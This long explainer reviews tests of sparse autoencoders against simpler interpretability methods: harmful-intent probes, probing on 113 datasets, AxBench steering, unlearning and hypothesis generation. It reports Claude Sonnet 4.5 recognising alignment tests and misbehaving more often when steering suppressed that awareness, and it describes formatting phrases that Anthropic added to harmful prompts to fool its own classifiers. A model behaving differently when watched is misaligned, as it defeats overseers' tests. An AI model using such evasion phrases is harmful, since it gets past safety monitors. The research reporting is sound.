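The SAEs' one clear success was helping the team find flaws in its dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that some of the harmless prompts were questions, whereas all the harmful ones were instructions. A classifier could therefore get many prompts right without learning anything about harm. The data also contained other accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the final comparison.

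A linear probe would not have revealed the problem so easily, because its weights do not come with labels. Smith and colleagues thought that without the SAE, they might never have noticed it unless they had read through the data. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found flaws of this kind with simpler tools. One method was to run a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages.

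Cleaning the data helped the linear probe as well. If the question marks had stayed in, the probe would presumably have learned to rely on them and done worse on prompts from elsewhere. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the initial data was "quite bad" and that simple probes did extremely well once the team had cleaned it. The linear probe with the near-perfect score was therefore trained on data that an SAE had helped to correct. The two tools can work together, even on different models. Because the flaw was in the prompts, researchers could check their data with Gemma 2's SAEs before training a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs.

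### What the near-perfect score means

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would probably be "a lot more impressed than they should be" by the 99.9% figure. He explained that these disguises stop a model from refusing a request but not from representing it as harmful, and that a probe can read this representation directly. But the disguises were designed to get past refusals, not probes. Attackers have had little chance to practise against probes, and nobody knows how well probes will work once they do.

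A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.999, a monitor can catch 98% of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts it will catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor could still help decide which prompts deserve a closer check that takes more resources, but a company could not simply block everything it flagged.

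Other linear probes have done much worse on prompts that only sound harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 harmful and harmless prompts that both used alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. On prompts from other sources, the probes flagged 29–42% of those that sounded harmful but were not. Their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's on the original prompts, but this advantage was as small as 0.03 for some models on the new ones. Tsatsos also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and that simple word counts did just as well.

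These results do not contradict DeepMind's. The share of prompts a probe flags depends on its threshold, whereas AUROC does not. Tsatsos also used different models and far fewer training prompts. DeepMind's training data included harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, which should have reduced the probe's reliance on alarming words. But Smith and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a text-only classifier, so part of their probe's success may have come from vocabulary or style. If so, the SAEs would still have done worse with the same prompts and labels, but it would be less certain that the linear probe had found a concept of harmful intent that the SAEs had missed.

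### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It would do less work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves but would keep using them as one tool among several. It had concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a magic bullet" that would make models easy to interpret with a little more work. But it expected them to be useful in some situations and was especially hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling failures in models.

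Smith and colleagues argued that the community's large investment in SAEs had made the most sense when it seemed possible that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Since this now seemed less likely, they speculated that the community was "somewhat over invested". Many retellings make this claim sound less tentative, perhaps partly because the summary at the top of the post leaves out "somewhat". Smith and colleagues also wrote that they did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them.

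The DeepMind team advised researchers who stayed with SAEs to pick a known flaw, work out its cause and show that a change reduces it, instead of looking for slightly better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction. It gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. It also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, since a researcher who no longer hopes to find a model's true concepts might reasonably give up some quality to save money. The team said it might return to SAE research if there was significant progress on the main problems or it found a particularly promising direction.

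DeepMind did not drop interpretability, though a common version of this story says it did. The team said it would turn to three other kinds of interpretability research: comparing models before and after further training, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) at first accurately describes the decision as a move away from SAEs, but then uses it to help argue for putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability as a whole. One method's failure on one task is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

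DeepMind also kept producing SAEs. Its second collection of tools, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), has more than a trillion parameters in total. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a base model has a counterpart that was trained further for the chat version. DeepMind had recommended much the same procedure in the March post, after comparing different ways to train SAEs for chat.

The new release also includes a penalty against latents that are active too often, another idea from the March post. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty does not prevent this, because it depends only on how often latents are active on average. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, each active on 1% of tokens. If 10 of them became active on half of all tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5%, the average would be the same, but the sum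 of the squared frequencies would be about 25 times as large. The team therefore added a squared term to the penalty. This removed most of the very active latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The team was unsure whether this was a real improvement, because those latents might have had meanings nobody had recognised, or the penalty might just have split them into less active latents that were equally hard to interpret.

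### Nanda's other reasons

The harmful-intent experiment was only part of the reason for the decision. Smith and colleagues called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Nanda said the same in an exchange on X, which Marks copied into the comments under the post, and listed the rest of the evidence. Attempts to use SAEs on several other downstream tasks had also failed. Researchers had found flaws in SAEs, including absorption, composition, missing concepts and low sensitivity, meaning that a latent often stays inactive on text that fits its description. The few successes involved either discovering things nobody had thought to look for or tasks that seemed "pretty niche and contrived". Nanda thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them should not be so hard.

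The other failures included the probing experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues and separate studies of steering and of unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). As an example of a niche success, the team mentioned a study in which SAEs did well with simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern that programmers use).

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose SAEs are equally likely to be a breakthrough or just a useful tool, and that a breakthrough would beat simpler methods on half of all tasks while a useful tool would do so on a tenth. One failure lowers the odds of a breakthrough from even to about 5 to 9, and four independent failures lower them to about 1 to 10. The actual failures were probably not independent, because most of the tasks involved a concept that the researchers had chosen in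 advance. If SAEs are poor at such tasks for a single reason, four failures provide little more evidence than one, and little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

Nanda admitted that it was awkward to announce an overall judgement in the same post as one experiment that contributed to it, especially as that experiment was the more "emotionally salient". Team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, said in the same exchange that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, not just SAEs. He also thought SAEs were still delivering too little to justify the field's investment in them.

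### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

The exchange on X began when Tom McGrath questioned the decision, arguing that methods that learn without labels are the only way to discover something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them cleanly, and break a model's activations down completely. Nanda still considered the first promising and said the team had tested the other two.

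Marks disagreed that the experiment tested either of them. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people could understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary linear probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good SAEs are. Marks was grateful for the experiment but thought the result showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had never been much reason to expect it to help.

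A simple example shows how a perfect SAE could lose this comparison. Suppose it has four relevant latents. Three track real signs of harmful intent, and each is correct on 95% of prompts of any kind. The fourth tracks an accident of the training data, such as the absence of a question mark, and is correct on 99% of the training prompts but only half of the others. Suppose also that the latents' errors are independent. A probe limited to one latent will use the fourth, because it is the most accurate in training, and will be correct on only 50% of unfamiliar prompts. A probe that gives all four the best weights for the training data will be correct on 99.8% of the training prompts and 93% of unfamiliar ones, because the three real signs together can outweigh the accidental one.

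The team had found a latent like the fourth one. The question-mark latent was interpretable, since it had a clear meaning and tracked something real in the text. A perfect SAE would have one too. A sparse probe trained on the original data would probably have chosen it, and the data may still have contained similar accidental patterns that nobody noticed.

Marks's objection is much stronger against the results for probes on one or a few latents, which are the ones people usually quote, than against the results for probes trained on SAE reconstructions. If an SAE missed nothing, a probe trained on its reconstructions would do as well as one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction probe did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, even though it was not limited to a few latents, so this part of the study does reveal a fault in the SAEs themselves.

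Nanda's answer was mostly practical. If the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been satisfied if the SAEs had done nearly as well as linear probes. But a large gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were not good enough. This inference is reasonable for single latents, which were far behind, but weaker for probes that use five or more latents, since Smith and colleagues describe the remaining gap as generally small.

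In reply, Marks accepted much of Nanda's other evidence but thought that some of it supported a different conclusion. Marks argued that poor reconstructions and unclear latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular, but that when an ordinary classifier beats an SAE, people should conclude that the task needs interpretability less than they thought. Marks counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier unless someone examines the direction it has learned, and in this comparison the probe only had to classify prompts. On this view, the experiment counts against interpretability as well as SAEs, and it gives no reason to switch from SAEs to another way of interpreting models.

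Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. In the example above, a person would exclude the latent for question marks, and a probe on the other three would correctly classify 99% of prompts of every kind. This test relies on people's ability to understand latents, whereas the team's sparse probes chose theirs automatically. Smith and colleagues pointed out that they had already done something similar by using latents to find accidental cues and removing those cues from the data. But removing the cues helped the linear probe too, so it could not give the SAEs an advantage.

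By the time they published, Smith and colleagues had doubts about their prediction as well. They wrote that they were now "a lot more confused" about whether even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They suggested four reasons why their sparse probes might have done worse:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. The people who label prompts may also draw its boundaries differently, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
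- The basic concepts may exist in the model, but the SAEs may have learned distorted versions of them.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAEs, so that a probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAEs may represent accidental cues as clearly as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

If the SAEs' concepts are distorted or incomplete, better training might solve the problem. If harmful intent has no simple description in terms of the model's concepts, better training will not help, and SAEs may be the wrong tool for many of the things people want to detect. If accidental cues are the cause, researchers could remove the corresponding latents by hand, much as Marks proposed. The team guessed that several of these problems were present. It thought the result was a bad sign for the practical value of SAEs but found it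 hard to draw a clear conclusion.

A reader of Smith and colleagues' post suggested that the model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical to it, and that the SAE may have found that concept correctly. A linear probe would still do better on the test, because researchers train it to match the human labels. The difference between the model's concept and the human one hardly matters to a company that wants to block harmful requests. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if a probe can piece together the human concept from whatever the model represents, "it's good enough for me". But someone who wants to understand the model needs to know which concept it uses. The reader therefore proposed using the probes to predict the model's own behaviour, such as predicting from only part of a prompt whether it will refuse the request. If SAEs did worse on that test too, it would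 be harder to argue that they had found the model's concepts and the researchers had been looking for different ones.

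## Other tests against simpler methods

Detecting harmful intent is only one task, and the result could be due to something peculiar to that concept or its data. Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on far more concepts. Some tested detection again, and others tested steering or unlearning.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each pairing texts with a yes-or-no question. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper put a headline on its front page. The team trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

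The team did not expect SAEs to help when there was plenty of clean, balanced data, but thought that limiting a probe to a few meaningful latents might help in harder conditions. So it cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as one in twenty examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For eight datasets, it also tested the probes on altered texts, such as translations.

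To measure what SAEs would add for someone who already had the other methods, the team picked whichever method scored best on validation data and recorded how well it did on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids the mistake of training probes on many different SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will sometimes beat a baseline by luck.

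With plenty of data, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still did not improve.

An extra option can make results worse because validation scores are noisy. Suppose the best baseline has a true AUROC of 0.90 on some dataset and the SAE probe has 0.88, and each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The researcher will wrongly choose the SAE probe about a quarter of the time, which lowers the AUROC by about 0.005 on average. SAE probes were not better on enough other datasets to make up for such mistakes.

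Validation data are unreliable when the labels are wrong or the test texts differ, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression under those conditions. The SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage with flipped labels and often did worse on altered texts.

The team then tried a test close to the one Marks had proposed, with a language model replacing the human reader. For three of the datasets where SAE probes had performed poorly on altered texts, they gave OpenAI's o1 descriptions of the eight best latents, told it how the test texts would differ, and had it rank the latents by relevance. On two of the three, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on altered texts, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the original drop, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

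A bigger problem was that relevant latents did not generalize. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

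The study may favour the baselines. It used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there, and some concepts might have cleaner latents in other layers. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Marks made a similar argument about the DeepMind test.

### Early gains and stronger baselines

Anthropic had obtained a more encouraging result in October 2024. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons and described the work in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. On synthetic prompts, latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, if the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). On a dataset labelled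 "human", raw activations at the last token did better.

SAEs had their clearest advantage on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in Base64. The classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the one that used raw activations.

Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw activations. If a latent tracks a concept, its highest value shows whether the concept came up anywhere in the prompt. A single raw activation usually has no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one mixes values from many tokens into a list that need not resemble the model's activations at any of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly.

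They therefore gave the baseline a better way to read the whole prompt, called attention pooling. The probe learns two directions, q and v. The first determines how much weight each token gets, and the second measures how strongly the token suggests the concept:

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with readings of 0.1, 5 and 0.2 along v, so only the middle one strongly suggests the concept. A last-token probe gives a score of 0.2, and averaging the readings gives 1.8. If the readings along q are 0, 4 and 0, a probe that uses them to weight the tokens puts 96% of the weight on the middle one and gives a score of 4.8. This probe can find one suspicious phrase in a long prompt without using an SAE.

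On a random selection of 60 datasets, the team compared three versions of the contest:

| SAE probe | Baselines | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Best of the two | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAE probes' wins in the second row disappeared once the baselines could also use the whole text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had suggested trying attention pooling on both latents and raw activations. But Kantamneni's team did not have their dataset, so it could not test whether an attention probe would also have closed the gap on translated prompts. That gap is hard to reconcile with the latent that missed "living room" in French. One difference is that Anthropic had trained its SAE on mostly biology text, which may have given it better latents for the task.

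The choice of baseline may also explain another positive result. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used latents from many tokens and beat baselines on datasets relevant to safety. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those baselines used only one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that this matters but warn against treating it as the whole explanation, because the two studies differ in other ways, such as how they select latents.

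Kantamneni's team also used SAEs to check datasets for errors. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and its output conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The latent was often right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from 25% of the labels. But the team later found that ordinary logistic regression also identified many mislabelled sentences.

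The latent's one remaining advantage was on the sentences with wrong labels, where it was right considerably more often than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels.

Another latent showed that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. The team also found this by running a linear probe over ordinary text. The SAE was more convenient because other people had already built the tools for reading its latents. It can also reveal several such patterns at once, whereas a probe's highest scores may show only the strongest.

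Anthropic's team had used a flaw of this kind to attack its own classifiers. From one latent, the team learned that requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit, were more common in the harmless training prompts. It added each of three such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. Phrases the team found using raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

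This is a success for SAEs, but the baseline was again weak. The team looked for phrases that triggered individual raw activations, which seldom mean anything by themselves. A stronger baseline would be to read the texts that the whole linear probe rates most harmless.

### A new design and two benchmarks

Better SAEs might eventually outperform simpler methods in these tests. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

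*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) describes a more recent attempt. Most SAEs learn one direction for detecting each latent and another for rebuilding the activation. This design first applies a learned transformation to the activation, then uses the same direction for both jobs. In October 2026 they reported that it clearly outperformed the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks, which cover 36 questions from eight datasets. On Kantamneni's 113 datasets, it improved only marginally on other SAEs, and at one layer a Matryoshka SAE did better.

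Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs "have addressed" the objections Kantamneni's team raised, but their results don't support this. They tested only the standard conditions, without scarce data, wrong labels or altered texts. Their SAE design also beat raw activations on SAEBench, but only when the probe could use at most 32 SAE latents or raw activations. A normal linear probe on Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, can use all 2,304 activations. Limiting it to 32 removes most of its advantage, although the limit makes sense for someone who wants a classifier small enough to read.

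The difference between the benchmarks matters because Chanin's audit had found that the test using the 113 datasets was more reliable. A design can improve on a small set of tasks without representing concepts much better in general.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

Steering might suit SAEs better than probing. Golden Gate Claude had made steering look impressive, and steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods of steering or detection, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

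For each concept, they had another language model write examples, and they gave most methods 144 examples to learn from. To test steering, they asked the Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

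score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
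| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It takes the average activations for examples with the concept and subtracts the average for examples without it. Prompting, which just tells the model to include the concept, beat every other method at steering.

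Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original gap came from the descriptions. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The synthetic examples evidently contained enough telltale words that a high score is weak evidence that a method reads a model's internal concepts well.

SAEs did beat linear probes at steering. A direction can separate two groups of texts very well and still have little effect when added to the model. But SAEs did worse than difference in means, so whether they look like the better steering tool depends on which baseline is used.

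Wu and colleagues blame the poor SAE scores at least partly on bad labels. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE latents, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the SAE scores poorly for failing to produce something its latent never represented. The other methods learn from examples of whatever the label describes, so a wrong label does not lower their scores in this way.

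### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each of the about 131,000 latents in an SAE, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They dropped rare tags, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

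These latents steered Gemma 2 9B much better than the ones in AxBench. On several forums they scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but still below prompting. With the "alcohol" latent turned up, for example, the model earned a good score of 1.5 by correctly translating "good evening" into French and then advising the user to drink responsibly.

Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a list of latents and labels, so their score reflects how a typical labelled latent performs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested some of the most promising latents, keeping only those that best matched a tag. When they used the original Neuronpedia labels for both selected and random latents, the selected ones still steered better. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing better latents, not only from describing them better.

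The comparison with LoRA is also less favourable than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen also present tuning the steering strength separately for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also tuned it for each concept.

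According to their subtitle, SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". This is true of some baselines in AxBench, such as the published scores for difference in means. But the result may not extend beyond Gemma, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products, mainly because a successful intervention confirms what a latent represents.

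Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another comparison, in which researchers tried to control the language of a Llama model's answers. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

### Making a model forget biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models while preserving everything else the models knew. They tested this with multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the first model.

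The researchers chose latents that were often active on text about biological weapons and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Setting such a latent to zero did almost nothing, so they had to set it to a negative value whenever it became active. In one case, they set a latent for evolution and adaptation to about −20 on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model switched from the right answer to a wrong one with more than 99% confidence, but its predictions for ordinary text changed little.

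If the latent had been the model's only source for the relevant concept, setting it to zero should have been enough. It wasn't, so the knowledge must also have been available elsewhere, and the negative value worked by overriding it.

The baseline, RMU, finetunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. SAEs did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and history, but appeared to do less damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the techniques for intervening with them would need to improve to match existing methods.

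They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by using the right latents to detect biology but pushing the activations in random directions. This made unlearning much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, so the directions mattered there. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have served mainly as a detector, and any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer.

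RMU has a similar weakness. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered much of the knowledge RMU was supposed to remove by removing a single direction from the activations. Neither method had clearly erased what the model knew. Later SAE methods either add a classifier to determine when to intervene or change the model's weights permanently. Lamsiyah and colleagues say a fair comparison of these methods would need to target the same knowledge and use the same attempts to recover it.

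### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The most practical comparison came from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. In the Google DeepMind team's account, the model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness by steering. Tim Hua wrote in the week of the release that the team used two kinds of direction, one from SAE latents related to evaluations and the other from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, one prompt might state that the following scenario is real and the other that it is fiction. Subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other gives the direction.

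Steering reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test and raised its rate of misbehaviour to about 8%, though Transformer noted in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* that the model still seemed at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The DeepMind team said that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. The team found this striking because one hope for SAEs was that they would provide cleaner directions than simple methods could.

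This evidence is less exact than an AUROC, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenarios were real. Steering might also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model in some other way, and the DeepMind team says that ruling this out is a core difficulty. Still, the researchers were working on an urgent problem in a leading model with good SAEs available, and two sentences worked at least as well.

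### Where the baseline decides the result

Some of these results hardly depend on the choice of baseline. Plain logistic regression matched or beat SAE probes under most conditions, and no method that steered with latents performed as well as prompting. But the results for max-pooled probes change a great deal when the baselines can read more than one token, and the results for steering change with both the baseline and how researchers pick the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly found advantages for SAEs that disappeared when they used better baselines, and they concluded that researchers should put as much effort into the baseline as into the SAE.

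In all of these comparisons, the researchers could name the concept in advance and illustrate it with examples, which makes simple methods very cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per synthetic example, so 144 examples of a concept cost less than a cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one pair of prompts was enough.

Wu and colleagues needed a list of concepts to generate the examples, and they took it from the labels of SAE latents. Their scores measure how well each method handles a concept that has already been named, and do not count the SAEs' contribution in supplying the names.

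## The defence that sparse autoencoders are tools for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs lost to simpler methods at probing and steering because the researchers had chosen the concepts in advance. They call a concept known if the researcher supplies it, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs or by telling a model to be less sycophantic. A concept is unknown if the method has to find it, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. On this view, SAEs may be powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts even if they are poor tools for acting on known ones.

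A concept can count as unknown even if researchers are familiar with it. Surprise, for example, counts as unknown if nobody knew beforehand that surprising headlines attract clicks. The claim that SAEs discover unknown concepts is therefore more modest than the hope that they will reveal dangers nobody has imagined.

The argument starts from the fact that an SAE needs no labels. It supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick those that meet a criterion, such as predicting clicks.

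Errors also do less harm in discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis. Such tests catch only wrong hypotheses, though. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, no later check will reveal the omission.

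Peng and colleagues base their case mainly on two successes, generating hypotheses about text and Anthropic's tracing of computations inside a model. The same five people also wrote the paper reporting the first success.

### Hypotheses about labelled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings. They convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on the embeddings. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, and strengthen its sparsity penalty until 20 latents remain. A language model describes each remaining latent, and each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

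They also prove that an imperfect description can be good enough. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and let S be the difference between the average outcome for texts that activate a latent and the average for the rest. Let S′ be the same difference for texts that fit the latent's description. Then

S′ ≥ S − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(q, q′)

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. q is the share of all texts that do not activate the latent, and q′ is the share that do not fit the description. If precision and recall are both 0.9, q and q′ are both 0.95, and S is 0.20, then δ is about 0.105. Even in the worst case, the described concept keeps nearly half of the latent's predictive difference.

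The team tested the method on headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a language model labelled new texts for each hypothesis. The table shows how many hypotheses remained significant when all 20 were in the same regression, which penalises repetitive hypotheses. The last two columns cover only the speeches.

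| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 |
| BERTopic, which clusters embeddings | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 |
| NLParam, which labels the units of a predictive network | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 905 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 575 |

The SAE produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the next best method produced 24. NLParam and HypoGeniC were too expensive to run on all the reviews and speeches, so they used at most 20,000 texts from each. But the gap was widest on the headlines, where every method could use all the data. The costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models, but the times include training the SAE. A cheaper version, which accepts the first description of each latent without checking it, cost $0.15 for the speeches and still did better than BERTopic.

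The SAE's advantage was mostly that it produced more distinct hypotheses. Together, its 20 hypotheses predicted the outcomes only slightly better than the best rival's on headlines (AUROC 0.69 against 0.66) and speeches (0.70 against 0.68), and slightly worse on reviews. HypoGeniC did well on reviews partly by restating the question, such as by proposing that unhappy reviewers express disappointment with the meal. The SAE's hypotheses named particular complaints, such as food poisoning and rude staff, which would be more useful to someone asking why ratings were low.

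This is the best evidence for the discovery defence, because the comparison includes serious competing methods, new data and training time. But the SAE describes a collection of texts, and its latents do not have to match the concepts that any language model uses, so its success here gives little support to the hope of cataloguing those concepts.

Researchers in other fields have taken an interest in the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts it to choose latents while accounting for other variables that the researcher specifies. Conference slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research list it among tools that can help economists generate hypotheses. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images. Peng and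 colleagues cite work on protein models in which latents predicted how well proteins withstand heat.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes a similar framework for economics, gives the superposition and linear representation hypotheses as reasons to expect each latent to have one meaning. An economist does not need either hypothesis to be true, because each proposed relationship still has to pass a test on data.

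### Comparing what models write

SAEs can also help researchers see how one model's answers differ from another's. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass both models' answers through a third model, the reader, which has a ready-made SAE, and look for latents that are active in more of one model's answers than the other's. Smith and Nanda, who had announced DeepMind's change of priorities that March, co-wrote the paper.

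The method found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. On average, it found larger differences than two methods that had a language model read the answers, and those methods used two to eight times as many tokens.

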